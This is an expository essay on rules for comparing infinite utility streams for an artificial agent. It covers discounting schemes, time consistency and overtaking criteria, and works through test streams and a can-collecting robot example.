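# Which Rule for Comparing Infinite Utility Streams Should an Artificial Agent Adopt?

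## Infinite utility streams and the conditions a ranking should meet

A utility stream is an infinite sequence of numbers, each giving the utility at one time step. Welfare economists use utility streams to compare policies that affect all future generations, with one entry per generation. Computer scientists use them for an artificial agent that collects a numerical reward at every step and has no fixed end date. In both fields, adding up each stream and preferring the larger total is the simplest way to compare two streams. This method works for finite sequences and some infinite ones, but it cannot rank streams whose totals are infinite or do not exist, and an agent that runs indefinitely will often have to choose between such streams.

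Economists have worked on the problem since at least 1928 and have proposed many replacements for the plain total. Pivato and Fleurbaey's 2024 survey, *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics*, covers overtaking, averaging and hyperreal criteria, among others. The replacements rank some streams differently, including some very simple ones, so it helps to decide in advance which conditions a good ranking should meet and which examples to test it on.

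### Why adding up fails

The T-th partial sum of a stream is the sum of its first T entries. The partial sums of (1, 1/2, 1/4, ...) are 1, 1.5, 1.75, ..., which approach 2, so the series converges and its sum is 2. A series diverges if its partial sums approach no finite number. The series for (1, 1, 1, ...) diverges because its partial sums are 1, 2, 3, ..., which grow without bound.

One can still give such a series a total by using the extended real numbers, which are the real numbers plus +∞, larger than every real number, and −∞, smaller than every real number. A total that grows without limit then has the value +∞. But there is only one positive infinity. Ord (2025) points out in *Evaluating the Infinite* that (1,1,1,...) and (2,2,2,...) both sum to +∞ and so count as equal, although (2,2,2,...) is better at every time. Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, presents the same two streams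 as possible lives of an immortal person, with every day worth one unit of well-being in one life and two in the other. Most people would prefer the life with the better days, but an agent that compares only the totals would be indifferent.

A finite change also leaves an infinite total unchanged, because +∞ plus a thousand is still +∞. If the total is infinite whatever the agent does, it gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another. Bostrom calls this general predicament "infinitarian paralysis". A reward-collecting agent is only partly paralysed. It still prefers (1,1,1,...) to a stream that drops to zero for good after a million steps, because the second stream's total is finite, but it has no reason to choose among futures whose totals are all infinite.

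Some streams have no total, even in the extended reals. Ord's example is 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ..., whose partial sums (1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, ...) swing ever more widely and tend to neither +∞ nor −∞. We also cannot compare two infinite totals by subtracting them, because +∞ minus +∞ is undefined. Subtracting entry by entry before summing is more promising. For example, (2,2,2,...) minus (1,1,1,...) is (1,1,1,...), which is positive everywhere. Several of the proposed rules depend on subtracting first.

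Ord answers the objection that no machine runs forever by arguing that infinities still arise unless one is absolutely certain that the future is finite, and sometimes even then. Suppose an agent reaches step t with probability 1/t. It will certainly stop at some point, but its expected number of steps is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which diverges. The same can happen when the risk of stopping is constant but unknown. If the risk per step is h, the expected run is 1/h steps, so a 1% risk gives 100 steps. If the agent thinks h is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some upper limit, the average of 1/h is infinite, because very small values of h contribute so much. If each step yields one unit of reward, the expected total reward is then infinite too.

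### Three sources of infinity

In the cases so far, the infinity comes from time that is endless or might be very long. Each step brings a finite reward, and there is no last step. Infinite value can also enter a decision in other ways, which need different treatment.

A gamble can have an infinite expectation even though every prize is finite. The standard case is the St. Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The St. Petersburg Paradox* calculates the expected prize as ½·2 + ¼·4 + ⅛·8 + ... = 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., which is infinite. The stream (1,1,1,...) produces the same series, but here the terms are possible outcomes of one game instead of successive moments. Moments come in a natural order, but outcomes can be grouped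 in more than one way, and in Ord's theory the grouping can change the answer. A related problem arises for very general artificial agents. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, finds that an agent whose hypotheses include all computable functions has undefined expected utilities if its utility function is unbounded.

A single prize can also have infinite utility. In Pascal's wager, that prize is salvation, and any positive chance of it outweighs every finite good. Hájek's *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* stresses that, for Pascal, adding a unit of utility to this prize does not make it greater. Bostrom notes that one can easily avoid the wager by denying that one values anything infinitely. Someone who holds that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts cannot make that denial when infinitely many steps each contribute at least some fixed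 positive amount, because the sum is then infinite.

The following sections mainly cover the case where time is endless and the reward at each step is finite. Infinite expectations and infinite prizes come up later, when the agent has to choose between gambles over streams.

### Agents, rewards and policies

The usual model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes which state it is in and picks an action. It then receives a reward, which is a single number, and moves to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the chosen action. A policy is a rule saying what the agent does in every situation, and it is stationary if the action depends only on the current state. The review *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) takes this model as its central object. (Reinforcement learning is the branch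 of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards.)

Sutton and Barto, in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, describe a mobile robot that collects empty soda cans in an office and whose battery is either high or low. It can search for cans, which drains the battery, or wait for someone to bring it one. When the battery is low, it can also recharge. Suppose, for simplicity, that a search always finds one can and takes the battery from high to low, that waiting brings in 0.4 cans on average, and that recharging takes one step and brings in nothing. The policy "search when high, recharge when low" then produces the stream (1,0,1,0,...) if the battery starts high and (0,1,0,1,...) if it starts low, while "always wait" produces (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, ...). All three streams sum to +∞, so a robot that compared totals would have no reason to search instead of waiting, or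 to begin searching today instead of after a million steps of waiting.

In Sutton and Barto's version, a search only sometimes drains a high battery, so the same policy can yield different rewards on different runs. We can then use the expected stream, whose entry at each time is the expected reward at that time. If a search leaves the battery high half the time, the expected stream from a high battery starts 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and settles towards 2/3. This is typical, because with finitely many states and actions, every stationary policy generates a periodic stream plus a remainder with a finite sum. Jonsson (2017) uses this fact in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*. Streams like (1,0,1,0,...) can thus come from a simple machine with a battery, as well as from theorists' puzzles.

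Textbooks distinguish tasks that end, such as a game of chess, from tasks that may continue forever. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the second kind "continual" and replaces the sum of rewards with the average reward. Sutton and Barto observe that without a final step the total "could easily be infinite", and for most of their book they give later rewards a smaller weight. Both approaches give the agent something finite to maximize, but each also changes what the agent prefers, in ways that can be described using the conditions below.

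### Five conditions on a ranking

A ranking of streams specifies, for some or all pairs, that one stream is at least as good as the other. It should be transitive, meaning that if u is at least as good as v and v is at least as good as w, then u is at least as good as w. A few other conditions recur in the literature. In *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*, Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018) state them for the utilities of successive generations, and Jonsson applies the same conditions to the rewards of a single agent.

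*Strong Pareto* says that a stream is better than another if it is at least as good at every time and better at some time. The adding agent violates this because it gives (0,1,1,...) and (1,1,1,...) the same total. It therefore has no preference for taking an extra unit of reward at the first step or, by the same reasoning, at any later step. *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (Nakamura, 2025) uses a weaker condition, which requires a strict preference only when one stream exceeds the other at every time by at least some fixed margin. This condition ranks (2,2,2,...) above (1,1,1,...) but does not determine whether (1,1,1,...) is better than (0,1,1,...).

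Under *Finite Anonymity*, swapping the utilities of two times leaves a stream's value unchanged. So does any rearrangement of finitely many entries, since it can be made from a series of swaps. An agent that breaks this condition cares about when a reward arrives as well as how large it is. Nakamura repeats an example from the economist Nicholas Stern: if the weight on utility falls by 1% each period, utility 100 periods away counts for only about 37% as much as utility now. An agent with those weights would give up ten units 100 periods from now to get four today.

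How much violating Finite Anonymity matters depends on what the numbers represent. If they are the welfare of successive generations, the condition expresses fairness, and the economist Frank Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". If they are cans collected by one robot, nobody is treated unfairly, and the condition requires only that a can next year count as much as a can today. Finite Anonymity also covers only rearrangements of finitely many entries. It does not make (1,0,1,0,...) and (0,1,0,1,...) equal, because turning one into the other requires swapping infinitely many pairs of neighbours.

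*Stationarity* requires that putting the same entry in front of two streams leaves their ranking unchanged. Jonsson and Voorneveld describe this as the economist Tjalling Koopmans's condition for dynamic consistency. Suppose an agent prefers five units today to six tomorrow, but also prefers six units the day after tomorrow to five tomorrow. The second pair is just the first with a zero in front, so the agent violates Stationarity. Today it plans to wait for the six, but if tomorrow it applies the same rule afresh, treating that day as the first, it will take the five even though it has learned nothing new.

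*Additivity* says that adding the same stream to both of two streams does not change how they rank. The adding agent violates this condition too. It is indifferent between (1,1,1,...) and (2,2,2,...), because both total +∞. Suppose the electricity it uses lowers utility by one unit per step, whichever option it picks. The options become (0,0,0,...), which totals zero, and (1,1,1,...), which totals +∞, so the agent now strongly prefers the second.

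Under additivity, the ranking of u and v depends only on the difference u − v, so comparing (2,2,2,...) with (1,1,1,...) is the same problem as comparing (1,1,1,...) with (0,0,0,...). Additivity also presupposes that a gain of one unit at one time is comparable with a loss of one unit at another, which economists debate when the gain and the loss fall to different people. This assumption is easier to accept for an agent whose designers have already put all its rewards on one scale.

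The last condition, *completeness*, requires that for any two streams, the ranking either places one above the other or counts them as equally good. A ranking based only on Strong Pareto is incomplete. It cannot compare (1,0,1,0,...) with (0,1,0,1,...), since each is better than the other at infinitely many times. This is different from ranking them as equally good. If they were equally good, adding 0.1 to the first entry of (1,0,1,0,...) would make that stream better, but Strong Pareto still does not rank the improved stream against (0,1,0,1,...). An agent with an incomplete ranking still has to act, so when it cannot compare its options, something outside the ranking determines its choice, such as the order in which the program lists them.

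These conditions are hard to satisfy together. According to *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024), complete rankings that meet both Strong Pareto and Finite Anonymity exist, but nobody can describe one explicitly. In *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) work out when a weaker Pareto condition allows a numerical score.

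### Six test streams

We will test every rule on the same six streams. Each sums to +∞, so the adding agent treats them all alike, but their partial sums grow in different ways.

| Stream | Partial sum after T steps | What it will reveal |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1,...) | T | Whether a rule gives steady, endless reward a finite value, an infinite one or none. |
| (2,2,2,...) | 2T | Whether a rule registers an improvement at every step, and how large it makes the difference. |
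| (0,1,1,...) | T − 1 | Whether the loss of one unit at one time, or equally a delay of one step, still counts against an endless future. |
| (1,0,1,0,...) | T/2, rounded up | Which constant reward per step, if any, a rule treats as a fair exchange for reward at every other step. |
| (0,1,0,1,...) | T/2, rounded down | Whether a rule cares about timing when two streams contain the same rewards in a different order. |
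| (1,2,4,...) | 2 to the power T, minus 1 | Whether a rule still works when rewards grow without limit, a case that many of the theorems exclude by assuming bounded streams. |

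## Discounting the future, at a constant rate or a falling one

The usual way to give an endless stream a finite value is to count later rewards for less. In geometric discounting, the agent multiplies the reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between zero and one, and adds up the results. In an example from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), γ is 0.95, so a reward of 0.7 that arrives in ten steps counts for 0.7 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.42. Economists and computer scientists use this rule more than any other. The main alternative form of discounting lets the rate fall as the agent gets older.

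### A constant rate

The weights 1, γ, γ², ... have a finite sum, S. Everything after the first term is γ times the whole series, so S = 1 + γS, which gives S = 1/(1 − γ). If no step yields more than r, the discounted total cannot exceed r/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and at most one unit per step, the total is at most 100 units, however long the agent runs.

Discounting that keeps the total finite also limits how far ahead the agent effectively looks. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, measures this distance by the effective horizon, the number of steps ahead that carries half of the remaining weight. For geometric discounting it is ln 2 divided by ln(1/γ). *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses an adjustable version, the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen fraction of the weight. The last column below sets that fraction at 1%.

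| γ | Ceiling at one unit per step | Steps that carry half the weight | Steps that carry 99% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 14 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 459 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 6,932 | 46,050 |

These numbers do not depend on the agent's age. An agent with γ = 0.95 looks 14 steps ahead both on its first step and after a million steps.

On bounded streams, geometric discounting meets four of the five conditions. It ranks every pair, it ranks a stream higher when any single step improves, and adding the same stream to both sides leaves the difference in value unchanged. Stationarity holds because putting the same entry in front of two streams multiplies that difference by γ, which cannot change its sign. Finite Anonymity fails because a reward counts for less when it moves to a later step.

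This failure affects ordinary choices. With a low battery, the can-collecting robot can alternate between recharging and searching, which is worth γ/(1 − γ²), or always wait, which is worth 0.4/(1 − γ). Alternating is worth more only if γ exceeds 2/3. A robot with γ = 0.6 therefore waits and collects 0.4 cans per step forever, when it could have averaged 0.5.

### Koopmans's argument for a constant rate

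Keeping totals finite is a technical reason to discount. Ord thinks it is a poor one, because discounting also changes how the agent ranks finite streams, whose utilities it could have added up without discounting.

Koopmans offered a different defence in his 1960 paper *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, deriving impatience from conditions on how someone ranks endless consumption programmes. Roughly, the conditions are that the ranking is continuous and stationary, that consumption in the first period matters, that preferences over one part of a programme are independent of the rest, and that there is a best and a worst programme. With a strong enough version of the independence condition, the ranking must follow a geometrically discounted sum of utilities.

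The core of the argument is easier to follow for utility streams. Suppose a ranking of bounded streams is complete and continuous and satisfies Additivity and Strong Pareto. Each step then has a positive weight, which is the value of one unit of reward at that step. Suppose one unit now is exactly as good as 1.05 units at the next step. By Stationarity, putting a zero in front of both streams doesn't change how they compare, so one unit at the second step is exactly as good as 1.05 units at the third, and so on. Each weight is therefore γ times the one before it, with the same γ at every step.

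Continuity then implies that γ is less than one. Under continuity, a strict preference must still hold after any small enough change in utilities, even if the change occurs at every step. If γ were one or more, a gain of even a billionth of a unit at every step would add up to more than any single loss, so no change would be small enough.

I think the last step is the one to resist.

A patient agent might well hold that a tiny gain at every future step outweighs losing one unit today, but this form of continuity rules out that view by assumption. Someone who rejects impatience can therefore accept that the derivation is valid and still reject continuity as a premise.

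### Weights fixed to dates

Hutter keeps the total finite without requiring a constant discount rate. The designer fixes a positive weight for each date on the agent's clock, with the weights adding up to a finite sum. At age k, the agent multiplies each future reward by the weight of its date, adds up the results, and divides by the sum of the remaining weights. The division expresses the value as a reward per step, so a stream with a reward of 1 at every step from now on has the value 1 at every age. It does not change which option is best, because every option's total is divided by the same number.

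Hutter recommends quadratic weights. A convenient version gives date k the weight 1/(k(k+1)), so the weights begin 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20. Each weight equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), so neighbouring terms cancel and the weights from date k onwards sum to 1/k. After another h steps the remaining weight is 1/(k+h), which is half of 1/k when h equals k. The effective horizon, meaning the time the remaining weight takes to halve, is therefore the agent's age. A reward 100 steps away counts for less than 1% of a reward now when the agent's age is 10, and for 25% when its age is 100.

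This rule is attractive because nobody has to choose a time scale in advance. Hutter compares the agent to people, who at age k rarely plan for more than the next k years. But the designer still has to decide when the clock starts. Restarting the agent with its clock at one makes it extremely short-sighted, with half of its total weight on the next step.

The table applies both schemes to the six test streams. Each entry is the constant reward per step that the agent would accept in exchange for the stream, if the stream started now.

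| Stream | γ = 0.95 | Quadratic weights, age 1 | Quadratic weights, age 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1,...) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (2,2,2,...) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (0,1,1,...) | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.990 |
| (1,0,1,0,...) | 0.513 | 0.693 | 0.502 |
| (0,1,0,1,...) | 0.487 | 0.307 | 0.498 |
| (1,2,4,...) | none | none | none |

As the quadratic agent ages, its values for the two alternating streams both approach 1/2, while the gap between the geometric agent's values stays the same. Quadratic discounting gives (1,2,4,...) an infinite value because the rewards grow faster than the weights shrink. Geometric discounting does too, unless γ is below 1/2.

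Other weights give the agent a longer horizon. If date k has weight 1/k^(1+ε), the horizon is still proportional to age, but the multiple grows quickly as ε shrinks, from about 3 at ε = 0.5 to about 1,000 at ε = 0.1. Hutter's near-harmonic weights, 1/(k ln² k), fall more slowly still. The weight remaining at age k is about 1/ln k, which halves when ln k doubles, around date k². An agent of age 1,000 therefore looks about a million steps ahead. The plain harmonic weights, 1/k, cannot be used because their sum is infinite.

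The universal weights are at the far end. They give date k the weight 2 to the power −K(k), where K(k) is the Kolmogorov complexity of k, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs k. If no valid program is the beginning of another, these weights sum to at most one, and no computable list with a finite sum falls off more slowly, apart from a constant factor. For any computable increasing function f, however fast it grows, some fixed share of the weight remaining at age k always lies beyond date f(k).

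Oddly, these weights would also make the agent care far more about a reward on date 10¹⁰⁰ than about the same reward slightly earlier, because such a round number has a much shorter program than most of its neighbours. No program can compute K exactly, so a real agent could only approximate the weights.

### Keeping to a plan

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, call a discounting scheme time consistent if, in every environment, the action the agent now plans for a later situation is the one it will choose when it gets there. They prove that a scheme is time consistent exactly when, for every age k, the weights the agent then gives to dates from k onwards are a constant multiple of the weights it gave those dates at the start.

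When an agent chooses between a reward on an earlier date and a larger one on a later date, its choice between those rewards depends only on the ratio of the weights it gives the two dates. If that ratio stays constant as the agent ages, so does its choice. If the ratio changes, the agent will reverse its choice for some pairs of rewards, namely those whose sizes have a ratio between the old and new ratios of the weights.

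Date-fixed weights always pass this test. Sliding weights, which depend only on the delay from now, pass only if each extra step of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same factor, which makes them geometric. The economist Robert Strotz had already shown this in the 1950s.

Lattimore and Hutter mention a well-known preference reversal. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but when the time comes they take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting, a sliding scheme that gives a delay of d the weight 1/(1 + κd), reproduces this reversal. With κ = 1 and delays in days, the $110 is initially worth 3.44 and the $100 is worth 3.23, so an agent plans to wait for the $110. Thirty days later the $110 is worth 55 and the $100 is worth 100, so the agent takes the $100.

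A quadratic agent's choice between $100 on one day and $110 on the next depends on the date. For dates k and k+1, the ratio of the weights is k/(k+2), so the agent takes the $100 if the earlier date is below 20 and waits for the $110 if it is above 20. It never reverses a plan, because it knew from the start what it would do on each date. An agent can therefore violate Stationarity and still keep its plans. Quadratic weights violate the condition because putting a zero in front of two streams moves every reward to a later date, which can change how the streams rank. They lead to broken plans only if the agent resets its clock at every step and treats each day as the first.

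Small departures from consistency do little damage. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the loss, judged by the agent's original weights, is at most about the sum of the differences between the sets of weights it uses along the way, so rounding errors in γ are harmless. But when the departures are large, the agent can end up with nothing, as in their example of an agent that always looks exactly two steps ahead and postpones its reward forever.

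An agent that knows its discount weights will change can treat its later selves as other players in a game. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, the agent can stop now for a value of 8 or continue to a choice between two paths, worth 9 and 5 by its present weights. Its next self will have different weights and choose the path worth 5, so stopping is the sensible choice. They prove that a policy from which no single self wants to deviate always exists in their setting. But there can be several such policies with different values, which they take as another reason to use consistent weights.

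Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, tested these ideas in AIXIjs, a browser-based platform for simulating simple agents. At each of 200 steps, the agent could take an immediate reward of 4 or move along a path that gave nothing until its sixth step, which gave 1,000. With geometric discounting, the agent took only the small rewards when γ was 0.4 or less, for a total of 792, and collected 33,000 when γ was 0.6 or more. A hyperbolic agent with κ = 1.8 planned at every step to take one more small reward and then set off for the large one, so it never set off. An agent that gave step k a fixed weight of 1/k^1.01 kept to its plans, taking small rewards for about 100 steps and then gradually switching to the large ones.

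The published weights do not fully explain these results. At κ = 1.8, setting off at once should be worth about 100 and setting off one step later about 89, so the agent had no reason to wait. The date-fixed agent should have gone for the large reward from the beginning. The difference may arise because the agents planned by random sampling, which only approximates the best plan.

The same hyperbolic weights do produce procrastination if the large reward is 120 instead of 1,000. Over the next seven steps, setting off now scores 12.3, taking one small reward first scores 14.2, and taking only small rewards scores 8.1. The agent therefore takes one small reward and plans to leave at the next step. At that step the three scores are the same, so it takes another small reward.

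### What lies beyond the horizon

An agent can discount consistently and still have too short a horizon for its task. *Universal Intelligence* and Hutter both point out that for every fixed horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. For example, looking five steps ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

The problem also affects learning. Hutter cites results that, for any γ below one, even an agent that updates its beliefs perfectly can settle permanently on the worse of two slot machines if it doesn't know their payouts in advance. Trying the other machine can lower the agent's expected reward now, and the discounted benefit of finding a better one is bounded, so after enough bad luck the agent stops trying. Raising γ with age would break time consistency, because the weights at different ages would no longer be multiples of each other. (A later section covers letting γ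 tend to one, which is a separate rule.) Quadratic weights avoid the learning problem. As the agent ages, it looks further ahead and so has more time to use what it learns, and it eventually does as well as an agent that knew the payouts all along.

Some recent results do not cover such weights. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) study an agent that learns to predict its own future reward without building a model of its environment. They prove that if the agent's hypotheses include the truth, it eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible value. The main proofs assume geometric discounting, and an appendix extends them to date-fixed weights that fall at least as fast as some geometric sequence. Quadratic weights fall more slowly than that, because the ratio of successive weights, k/(k+2), tends to one.

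This restriction reflects a practical difficulty. The agent learns from stretches of its own past that are at least as long as the span of future steps carrying nearly all of the remaining weight. With quadratic weights, an agent of age k must look 99k steps ahead to cover 99% of that weight, but it has only k steps of past to learn from.

Ramsey's objection that discounting is unfair to later times applies to every scheme in this family, though to different degrees. At the first step, an agent with quadratic weights gives everything after step 1,000 only about a thousandth of the total weight, while an agent with γ = 0.9999 gives it 90%. For cutoffs later than about step 117,000, the quadratic agent gives the remaining future the larger share.

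A more precise complaint is that discounting creates what the economist Graciela Chichilnisky called a dictatorship of the present. This means that whenever the ranking places one stream above another, there is some date after which no change to either stream could reverse their order. If rewards are bounded, any weights with a finite sum have this effect, because the weight left after a late enough date is too small for later changes to close the gap between the streams.

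Suppose every reward lies between zero and one. An agent with γ = 0.99 would give up all reward from step 460 onwards for one extra unit at the first step. A quadratic agent also has a cut-off at every age, but it moves further away as the agent gets older. For one extra unit now, the agent would give up everything from step 3 onwards at age 1, and everything after date 10,100 at age 100.

Raising γ moves the cut-off too, but it does not make an agent more patient in the sense that Whitmeyer (2024) defines in *Comparative Patience*. Under that definition, one agent is more patient than another if delays never reduce the value it places on a stream by a larger proportion. Over an infinite future, two geometric agents with different factors never stand in this relation. Suppose a stream gives one unit of utility now and another in 50 steps, and the second unit is delayed by one step. An agent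 with γ = 0.99 loses about 0.38% of the stream's value, while an agent with γ = 0.9 loses only about 0.05%, because it gave the later unit little weight to begin with.

### Discounting as a chance of stopping

Interpreting the discount as a risk of death answers much of this criticism. Lattimore and Hutter note that one can justify geometric weights by supposing that the agent has a probability 1 − γ of dying at each step. It is then still running t steps from now with probability γ to the power t, so the expected undiscounted total equals the discounted total. Later rewards count for less only because the agent believes it is less likely to be there to collect them, so Ramsey's charge no longer applies.

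On this reading, γ is an estimate that can be wrong. Setting γ = 0.99 assumes a 1% risk of stopping at every step. If the true risk is one in a million, the survival argument supports γ = 0.999999 instead of 0.99. The argument also assumes that the agent cannot influence the risk. If searching for cans wears out the robot's motors, fixed weights cannot represent the added risk, which belongs in the model of the environment. Lattimore and Hutter discuss a proposal to put every reason for discounting into the environment. The agent then needs no discount weights, but the proposal works only in environments where late rewards shrink toward zero, which excludes (1,1,1,...).

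A constant but unknown risk, discussed earlier, is a harder test. If the agent considers every per-step risk between zero and one equally likely, its average chance of surviving t steps is exactly 1/(t+1), which falls much more slowly than any geometric sequence. If the upper limit is 10% instead, the chance of surviving 1,000 steps is about 1%. With a known risk of 5%, the average of that range, the chance would be less than one in 10²².

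The decline is slow because each step the agent survives is evidence that the risk is low. After t steps, it estimates the risk at the next step as 1/(t+2). Ord describes the general pattern, in which the effective discount rate falls over time towards the lowest plausible risk. But the weights 1/(t+1) are harmonic, so their sum, the expected lifetime, is infinite, and treating the weights as survival probabilities brings back the problem that discounting was supposed to remove.

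These weights also equal hyperbolic weights with κ = 1. An agent will reverse its plans if it restarts the weights at every step without updating its estimate of the risk on having survived. If it does update, its new weights are the same multiple of the old ones at all remaining dates, so it keeps its plans.

Whether the expected lifetime is finite depends on how much probability the agent gives to risks close to zero. If it gives a risk of h a probability density proportional to h, so that very small risks are very unlikely, its chance of reaching step k is 2/(k(k+1)). These are the quadratic weights, apart from a factor of two, and the expected lifetime is two steps. A minimum risk above zero also makes the total finite. If the probability is spread uniformly between one in a billion and one, the expected lifetime is only about 21 steps, and lowering the minimum to one in 10¹⁸ doubles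 it. But an agent with no evidence for such a minimum, or with any positive probability that it will never stop, still has to compare options whose expected totals are infinite.

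## Overtaking and catching-up: comparing totals at ever later dates

Discounting keeps totals finite by shrinking later rewards. An agent can instead leave rewards at full size, compare the totals of two streams up to some date, and check whether the stream that is ahead stays ahead as the date moves later. Economists worked out three versions of this comparison in the 1960s, building on earlier studies of national saving.

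### From Ramsey's Bliss to partial sums

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should save if it lasts forever and does not discount future enjoyment. He avoided infinite totals by assuming that the economy could reach, or come ever closer to, a highest obtainable rate of enjoyment, which he called Bliss. The best plan is then the one with the smallest total shortfall from Bliss, and a nation that saves enough can keep that total finite.

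Ramsey's solution is that the rate of saving, multiplied by the marginal utility of money, should equal Bliss minus the current rate of utility. In his illustration, Bliss is 8 units of utility a year. A family with £500 a year should spend £200, which yields 3 units, and save £300. At that level of spending, an extra pound adds about 1/60 of a unit, and 300 times 1/60 equals 5, the difference between Bliss and the family's current 3 units. Ramsey conceded that this is far more saving than anyone would normally suggest.

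The method needs a ceiling that the better plans approach quickly. The stream (1,2,4,...) has no ceiling, and (1,0,1,0,...) falls short of a ceiling of 1 at every other step, so its total shortfall is infinite. In 1965 Atsumi and von Weizsäcker dropped the ceiling and compared plans directly with each other. Gale proposed a variant in 1967. Brock derived the approach from axioms in *An Axiomatic Basis for the Ramsey-Weizsacker Overtaking Criterion* (1970).

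### Three criteria with overlapping names

Let D(T) be the T-th partial sum of u minus the T-th partial sum of v:

D(T) = (u₁ − v₁) + (u₂ − v₂) + ... + (u_T − v_T)

The three criteria differ in what they require of D(T) at late dates.

- Catching-up criterion: u is at least as good as v if there is a date T₀ such that D(T) ≥ 0 for every T ≥ T₀.
- Overtaking criterion: u is better than v if there is a date T₀ such that D(T) > 0 for every T ≥ T₀.
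- Gale's criterion: u is at least as good as v if lim inf D(T) ≥ 0 as T → ∞.

The lower limit (lim inf) in Gale's criterion is at least zero if, for any positive margin, D(T) eventually stays above minus that margin. A stream whose total always trails another's can therefore still count as at least as good under Gale's criterion, provided the deficit shrinks to zero, which catching-up does not allow. Two streams are equally good under Gale's criterion if D(T) tends to zero, but under catching-up only if their partial sums are equal from some date on.

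Authors use these names inconsistently. Jonsson and Voorneveld use "overtaking" for what this section calls the catching-up criterion, and "catching-up" for Gale's criterion. Asheim, d'Aspremont and Banerjee (2008), in *Generalized time-invariant overtaking*, use "catching up" as this section does. In the version published in 2010, they replace that criterion with the strict overtaking criterion and count streams as equal when their partial sums eventually coincide.

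Some variants differ in substance as well as name. In *Treating the Future Equally*, Cai and Nitta compare partial sums by their ratio instead of their difference. The ratio can tend to one despite a permanent gap between the sums. For (0,1,1,...) and (1,1,1,...), the ratio at date T is (T − 1)/T, although the first stream's total is always one unit lower.

### The test streams

The table compares the test streams in pairs, along with some streams that the can-collecting robot could produce. "First" means the criterion ranks the first stream higher.

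| Streams compared | D(1), D(2), D(3), D(4), ... | Catching-up and Gale | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,2,2,...) and (1,1,1,...) | 1, 2, 3, 4, ... | First | First |
| (1,1,1,...) and (0,1,1,...) | 1, 1, 1, 1, ... | First | First |
| (1,2,4,...) and (2,2,2,...) | −1, −1, 1, 7, ... | First | First |
| (1,0,1,0,...) and (0.4,0.4,0.4,...) | 0.6, 0.2, 0.8, 0.4, ... | First | First |
| (1,0,1,0,...) and (0.5,0.5,0.5,...) | 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0, ... | First | No ranking |
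| (1,0,1,0,...) and (0,1,0,1,...) | 1, 0, 1, 0, ... | First | No ranking |
| (1,0,1,0,...) and (0.4,1,0,1,0,...) | 0.6, −0.4, 0.6, −0.4, ... | No ranking | No ranking |

All three criteria handle the cases where plain addition failed. They rank a stream higher when it gains at every step or at just a single step, and they work even when rewards grow without limit. They also correct the robot's impatience from the previous section, because they rank alternating between searching and recharging above waiting from either battery level.

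None of the criteria has a date after which rewards stop mattering. An agent using any of them would give up a million units now for an extra thousandth of a unit at every later step, because the total gain would equal the loss after a billion steps and exceed it at every step after that.

Under catching-up and Gale's criterion, no constant reward is exactly as good as (1,0,1,0,...). This stream is better than every constant reward up to and including 0.5 and worse than every larger one. The stream (0,1,0,1,...) is better than every constant reward below 0.5 and worse than 0.5 and every larger one. Both criteria therefore rank the constant stream of 0.5 strictly between the two alternating streams.

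For periodic streams, an agent can apply the criteria with a short calculation. If the differences u − v average more than zero over a period, D(T) grows without limit and u is better. If they average zero, D(T) repeats, and the agent only has to check its sign over one period. If D(T) is positive at some dates in the period and negative at others, none of the criteria ranks the pair.

### The price of a one-step delay

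The last row of the table is a choice the robot could actually face. With a full battery, it can start alternating now, or wait one step for 0.4 cans and then start. More generally, suppose the agent can have u now, or receive c first and then have u one step late, written (c,u). Nearly everything in the two partial sums cancels, leaving

D(T) = u_T − c.

At each date, the comparison depends only on whether that date's reward is above or below the compensation. For u = (1,0,1,0,...), the reward alternates between 1 and 0, so all three criteria leave u and (c,u) unranked for every c strictly between 0 and 1. The limit-discounted criterion of the next section ranks u higher when c < 1/2, ranks (c,u) higher when c > 1/2, and ranks them equally when c = 1/2.

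Gaps of this kind can leave the agent worse off. Suppose the robot's only decision is when to start alternating, and it is programmed to wait whenever the ranking leaves the choice open. It waits one step, faces the same unranked pair, and waits again. Its stream is now at best (0.4,0.4,1,0,1,0,...), and all three criteria rank that below starting at once, because D(T) is 0.6 at the first date and 0.2 at every later one. Each wait was permissible when the robot chose it, but the two together are a definite loss. If the robot keeps waiting, it collects 0.4 cans per step forever.

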